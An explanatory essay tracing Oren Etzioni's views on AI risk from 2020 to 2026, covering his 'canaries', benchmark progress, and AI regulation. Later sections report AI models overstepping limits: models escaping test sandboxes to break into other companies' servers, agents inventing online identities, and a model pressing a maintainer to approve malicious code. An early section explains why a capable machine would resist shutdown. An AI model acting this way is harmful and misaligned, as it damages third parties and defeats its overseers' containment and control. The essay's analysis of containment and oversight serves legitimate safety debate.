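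He gave two reasons for not starting sooner. First, worrying about a distant catastrophe distracted people from present problems, such as unemployment and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Second, he thought the case for preparing anyway resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is eternal. He wrote that arguments from infinite harm can justify anything, since one can equally imagine a god who sends people to hell for Christian acts.

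### Would the warning come in time?

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence..."*, soon posted on LessWrong, replied to every part of the article. Its writer agreed with much of it, and even expected no machine to formulate its own learning problems within the next ten years. The writer objected mainly to the phrase "ample time". Etzioni was looking for signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", and it is hard to see how such a sign could also leave plenty of time. The reply, which appeared as COVID-19 was starting to spread, compared him to someone who would fund disease control only after a local outbreak, on the grounds that every pandemic begins with one.

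The time needed for preparations depends on how hard they are, and Etzioni made them sound easy. A commenter on *New article from Oren Etzioni*, another LessWrong post, wrote that an off switch is trivial to design for a machine that isn't trying to stop anyone from pressing it, but "actually quite hard" for one smart enough to know about the switch and remove it. Even without a survival instinct, such a machine would have a reason to prevent shutdown, because it would usually achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, after being turned off. Nobody could fully test a solution on the machines of 2020, which were not capable enough to resist.

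If the safety work takes 20 years and the canary dies ten years before human-level AI arrives, people who waited for the canary will finish ten years late. The same commenter imagined a student who gets an assignment in August, due in March, and decides to start when it snows. Snow is a sign that March is coming, but it doesn't help with the assignment. Etzioni's defenders could reply that researchers can test safety methods better on systems that exist. That is a good reason to expect later work to be more productive, but it doesn't show that the work will be finished in time.

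Aryeh Englander, who wrote the post, raised a different problem. Englander (2020) pointed out that engineers might achieve the abilities Etzioni listed but be unable to use them because of safety concerns. A canary that dies only when human-level driving is on the roads could then stay alive after the technology had arrived. Englander also noted that Etzioni seemed to concede that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared for it, and that it would come soon after human-level AI. The remaining disagreement was mostly about dates and how much warning there would be.

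The comparison with Pascal persuaded few of these critics. According to the LessWrong reply, the chance of human-level AI arriving soon, even if small, was much higher than the chance of a car accident today, and people wear seat belts. In Etzioni's own 2016 poll, a small minority had expected superintelligence within 25 years, which is hard to square with the tiny probabilities that the comparison implies. Like Dafoe and Russell, a commenter on Englander's original post objected that Bostrom's case for preparing doesn't depend on the danger being close. Etzioni's objection is a good one against anyone who thinks that a large enough catastrophe makes its probability irrelevant, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the catastrophe is reasonably likely and far off.

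There was also evidence that AI was already making progress on one canary. The trophy question is a Winograd schema, a sentence in which a pronoun is clear only to someone who understands the situation. A commenter on the LessWrong reply noted that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019, had raised the best score for language models on such questions from 63 to 71 percent. People scored about 92 percent, so GPT-2 had closed more than a quarter of the gap between earlier models and people. Another commenter thought the schemas were a poor test, since a program could get good at that format without understanding much else.

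Etzioni's idea of canaries, or early warning signs, had more influence than his particular list, which he had called illustrative. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for identifying such signs and tried it on two examples, AI that could undermine democracy and progress toward high-level machine intelligence. They wanted the warnings to help govern AI in advance, while Etzioni had used them mainly to argue that there was no hurry.

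### Etzioni on GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It was a much larger test of Etzioni's views, and in the October interview John Etchemendy of Stanford HAI asked him whether it was intelligent, or at least on the way there.

Etzioni called GPT-3's behavior remarkable and mentioned that it could even write software. But he compared the excitement to that of the 1950s, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved mathematical theorems and people thought human-level intelligence was near. He was suspicious of GPT-3 because its method was so simple. Calculating which word is likely to come next "doesn't mean you're reading", he said. He answered "resoundingly no" to the question of whether it understood a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. Children can start using a word after hearing it once, while GPT-3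 needed an enormous amount of text. He left open the possibility that machines might reach intelligence by another route, as a Boeing 747 flies without being like a bird.

He also said that he would test a supposedly intelligent machine by giving it the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, before any small talk. This was a much clearer standard than "understanding" because a machine could either meet it or fail.

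Etzioni worried more about how people would use AI than about AI taking over. With an election weeks away, he expected forged text, audio and video to deceive people, and said that "the fabric of reality is under siege". He still considered the fear of a takeover a distraction, and put that danger decades or "maybe even centuries" away. He said that the warning signs he called canaries had not appeared, though he didn't want anyone to be "completely complacent".

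Neither man brought up Etzioni's 2018 statement to Massie that a system able to work across multiple tasks without retraining for each would be a major breakthrough. Etchemendy had opened the interview by saying that GPT-3 did surprisingly well on some language benchmarks without additional training for them. The benchmarks all used text, so GPT-3 was far from the general system Etzioni had described. But it was a step toward the milestone he had chosen, less than three years after he told Congress that the field was very far from it.

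## General-purpose AI and Etzioni's later views, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, two months after Etzioni stepped down as head of AI2, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft a letter, explain a joke or fix a computer program without retraining between requests. In 2018, less than five years earlier, he had told Congress that such generality would be a major breakthrough and that the field was very far from it.

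"The biggest surprise is that AI used to be narrow," Etzioni told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, in December 2023, recalling that engineers once had to start from scratch for each application. He described the new general tools as almost the "love child" of a search engine and the "somewhat limited but very real intelligence" of AI systems. He didn't think anyone in the field had predicted how quickly they would arrive. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had come closer than most to predicting this when he told Congress in June 2018 that the growth in computing power made it unwise to rule out human-level AI.

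### The tests he had proposed

Etzioni's forecast about the Turing test was much better. He expected machines to pass it well before the twenty years another witness suggested, and thought that passing it would prove little except human gullibility. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the results of a controlled version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were students and online workers. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

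The other results support his remark about gullibility. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent of its games. GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent without the character, which means that much of its success came from the character. But in 2020 Etzioni had left the full Turing test off his list of warning signs because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, so he evidently had in mind a far harder test than a five-minute chat.

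He had also proposed giving a supposedly intelligent machine the SAT. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's scores as 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in math. The College Board had dropped the essay section by then.

Common sense is harder to score. Researchers at Etzioni's own institute had made great progress on the kind of question he put to Alexa, about a trophy that doesn't fit in a bag, before he wrote about it. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) trained a model on thousands of similar questions, which then answered 90 percent of the original set correctly. They doubted that this showed common sense, and built a harder set on which the best model scored 79 percent and people scored 94. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on the harder set in 2023. Machines now have much more than the "modicum" of common sense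 that Etzioni could not find in 2018.

By early 2026 Etzioni was complaining instead that AI was unreliable. He told GeekWire at a public event that an AI system might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. This criticism is more useful than his old one because an engineer can measure how often a system fails. It is also a smaller criticism, because an unreliable system still does the job well some of the time.

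Etzioni's forecast for human-level intelligence, "20, 25 years and beyond", can't be judged yet because the earliest date it allows is 2038. But he based it on what machines could not do in 2018, and they can now do most of those things.

### The canaries

In 2020, Etzioni proposed four "canaries", milestones meant to warn of human-level AI. Judged by his own trophy example, AI has reached the milestone for substantive conversation. The other three need more careful assessment.

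Etzioni had wanted a machine that formulates its own learning problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a language model that invents programming problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. It earns more reward for problems that it can solve only some of the time. A separate program checks the answers, and people supply no examples. This resembles Etzioni's example of a teenager practicing her parking, except that she also decided that she wanted to drive, while people chose the model's subject and reward.

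Self-driving cars have met his standard in some places. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars without a human driver with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. But Etzioni said in advance that limited self-driving would not count, and Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen, so by his rule they are not yet the warning sign he described.

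Etzioni had asked for an AI doctor that could interview patients as well as read images. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 cases and consult by text with either a Google system called AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage, since few of them normally work by text chat. AMIE interviewed patients well but did not examine them, which is also part of a doctor's job.

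So the warning signs Etzioni called canaries have not all appeared at once or on a clear date. Englander foresaw part of this in 2020, when he pointed out that abilities might exist before people used them widely. Etzioni had offered the canaries as a reason to wait, but warning signs that need this much interpretation are little help to a government deciding when to act.

### The statements of 2023

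Etzioni did not come to worry about human extinction after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk. AI2's list of his work includes a 2022 essay titled "AI's progress isn't the same as creating human intelligence in machines". In October 2023 he discussed existential risk again on the podcast Computing Up, along with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

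Two public statements that spring took the opposite view. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. It had more than 27,000 signatures by May 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

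Neither organization displayed Etzioni's name among its prominent signatories. Those lists leave out most of the people who signed, so he may have signed, but that would have been a sharp reversal, since he had opposed a moratorium in his testimony to Congress.

Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, who had both answered Etzioni's 2016 poll, signed the extinction statement, as did Eric Horvitz, whom Etzioni had quoted to Congress. Hinton and Norvig may have changed their minds about the danger since 2016, but the poll can't show whether they did, because its only question was when superintelligence would arrive.

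Etzioni's own fears in 2023 were about elections and a few companies controlling AI. He told GeekWire he was "terrified" of what cheap forgeries could do to the 2024 vote, and he founded a nonprofit, TrueMedia.org, to detect them. He wanted "strong regulations", public education, and technical marks showing where a video came from. He also hoped for a "Linux of language models", a free alternative that anyone could run, to counter the concentration of power.

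### Agents and the meaning of autonomy

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running programs or using websites. Agents matter to Etzioni's case because they have both intelligence and autonomy, which he had told Congress to treat as separate. Of his 2018 examples, only his seven-year-old son had plenty of both, but an agent that can write software and has permission to run it on the internet does too.

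AI systems became able to act autonomously without developing a will, much as Etzioni's example of the computer virus suggested they might. Companies connected capable models to tools and let them work. Etzioni contributed by co-founding Vercept, a startup whose agent looks at a computer screen, finds the buttons and does the user's task. He told GeekWire that he realized what was missing while following ChatGPT's instructions step by step, when he finally asked it whether it worked for him or he worked for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Vercept in February 2026.

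At the same event he rejected a claim by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that people were witnessing the birth of a digital species. "These are still tools," Etzioni said. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf." But he also called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare", because agents with access to their owners' private information were reading posts that anyone could have written to manipulate them.

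His view is consistent with what he told Congress about self-driving cars, which he considered tools because they don't decide where to go. A person likewise gives an agent its task, but the agent decides how to carry it out, and the trouble that summer came from those decisions.

### The break-ins of July and August 2026

Between July 21 and August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other companies' systems. The tests measured the models' hacking skills and were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment. One OpenAI model got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had invented online identities to gain access to real people and companies.

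The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that ran evaluations. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, found both explanations plausible but noted that outsiders could not check them. He added that some security researchers suspected the companies of boasting, since calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. Mickens said that as recently as 2025, people had told researchers like him that they were guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality".

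The models did this to raise a score, which didn't require any desire for freedom or power. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained that models pursue a goal by any means available unless somebody has trained them not to. Dafoe and Russell had made the same point in 2016, and the assistant that frees disk space by deleting its owner's work is another example of it.

### "Murphy's Law of AI"

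Etzioni also saw the break-ins as support for his views. In an August column for GeekWire, he wrote that they should have surprised nobody because they followed what he had long called Murphy's Law of AI: "Anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong." In one exercise, Claude needed an online account that required a phone number, so it tried several ways to get one without being told to. He thought worse could follow, and imagined a warehouse robot that is told to clear an obstruction and treats the person in front of it as one. "None of this requires superintelligence," he wrote. "It requires an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard."

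The usual remedy is better alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared forming Claude's character to raising a child, and hoped that in 2026 Claude would "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution, the principles Anthropic trains it on. Etzioni replied that "almost never" is not a safety property, because agents that behave well 99.9 percent of the time would still misbehave 5,000 times a day if they carried out five million daily tasks. He also thought the aim of alignment was incoherent, because people disagree about whose values a machine should follow. And alignment does not protect against people who remove a model's safety training.

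He proposed "bounded autonomy" instead: "Bound what an agent can touch rather than what it wants." People set the limits in advance, and software that the model doesn't control enforces them. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did. A bounded system would have had no access. He compared this to a circuit breaker, which protects a house whatever caused the surge. In 1994 he and Weld had put their safety constraint inside the softbot's planning, but he now wanted it outside the agent so that the agent couldn't reason its way past it.

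This is sound engineering advice whatever one's view of superintelligence, but it has gaps as an alternative to alignment. Unlike electricity, which doesn't look for a way around a circuit breaker, an AI model can get past its boundaries, as OpenAI's model did when it got out of its sandbox. His arithmetic also applies to boundaries, since one that holds 99.9 percent of the time fails as often as a model that behaves 99.9 percent of the time. Boundaries also don't help with people who strip out safety training, because they are unlikely to put boundaries around the resulting model. The free models that Etzioni wanted in 2023 make this problem harder.

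The column also includes some evidence for alignment. Anthropic's newest model identified its target as real without being told and stopped, though later than the company wanted. An agent that stops at a gap in its containment is safer than one that goes through, and a company can work on both the agent's behavior and its containment.

Etzioni admits that limiting AI agents has drawbacks. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access because it could not otherwise measure what they could do. Ordinary users face the same choice, since blocking an agent from sending email prevents it from sending the wrong one but also makes it much less useful as an assistant.

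He also returned to his off switch, answering two objections. The first was that machines act too fast for people, and he replied that stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers. The second was that a machine might talk its operators out of using the switch. In reply, he described how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. The institute said that the margin was narrow and had depended on one person's vigilance, and Etzioni took this as a reason to build better barriers. He wrote that both objections, in their extreme form, assume that AI is omnipotent. But they require only that a machine be better at finding holes than its makers are at closing them, and at least one model had already found a hole that OpenAI missed.

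### The debate with Tegmark

In October Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, in a video for the New York Post. Years earlier the two had appeared together on the Seattle radio station KUOW, and both were optimistic about AI. Etzioni said that people were afraid of AI and shouldn't be, and Tegmark wanted "more focus on the upside".

In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) writes that he and Tegmark now disagree about whether OpenAI's breakout was a case of rogue AI or of human error. The two descriptions are compatible, since people left a gap and a model went through it without being told to. The choice between them mainly affects what to expect next. If the problem was a badly built sandbox, a better one should fix it, but if capable models tend to find gaps, each new model will need a better sandbox than the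 last. Etzioni's August column supports both readings, since he blames imperfect boundaries but also warns that more can go wrong as AI becomes more capable.

They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, and that corporate self-regulation won't work. Etzioni had never put much faith in the companies' promises. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI* records a panel where a moderator asked him about the voluntary safety principles that seven companies accepted at the White House in 2023. "I think they're lovely, lovely principles," he said. "Can we get to work now?" He did like the provisions on transparency and pre-launch testing. Cappos gives the economic reason for Etzioni's doubts, that a company in a race has little incentive to restrain itself if its rivals don't.

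### Applications, research and the new laws

If companies can't regulate themselves, government has to decide what to regulate, and in 2018 Etzioni proposed regulating applications. He still takes this approach to elections. Etzioni (2026), in *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads*, proposed that a political ad showing somebody who didn't agree to appear in it should carry a plain-language label or stay off the air. This rule is better than the "AI inside" label he suggested to Congress because it depends on whether a person consented, so nobody has to decide which software counts as AI.

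Several states have meanwhile begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

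These laws fall between Etzioni's two categories. They don't forbid any research, but they apply to a company because of the model it trains, whatever people use the model for. In 2018 a rule for cars covered the AI in cars. Regulating the model itself makes sense now because people may use the same one to tutor children and screen job applicants, and a fault in it turns up in every use.

The break-ins are an even harder case for a rule that covers only applications, because they happened during testing, before the use that such a rule would govern. Etzioni's principle of human responsibility does apply, since it would hold a company responsible for its model's intrusion as it would for an employee's, but only after the damage was done. If a legislature made his bounded autonomy compulsory to prevent further break-ins, the law would have to regulate work inside the laboratories, which he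 had asked government not to do.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and wanted government to be able to block risky training. This is the clearest conflict with what Etzioni told Congress, because training frontier models is itself the research. Amodei, who heads the company that bought Etzioni's startup, also opposes a general pause.

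In July, employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, Democracy Now! reported. Etzioni's argument about competition doesn't apply to a slowdown that rivals join. He is not against agreements in principle, and in 2019 he published an article in The Hill titled "We have the basis for an international AI treaty".

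Congress has also argued about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after its supporters had cut it from ten years to five. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the measure would have removed nearly all state laws aimed at AI without replacing them. A 2026 bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws for three years. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues against even that, because independent legislatures try more ideas than a single regulator would. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for dangers such as existential risk and let states go further.

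Etzioni does not appear to have taken a public position on the three state laws, Amodei's plan or federal override. His testimony is a poor guide to what he would say. He complained about a patchwork of state rules for cars, and he wanted Congress to replace it with a federal rule, which the 2025 moratorium did not include.
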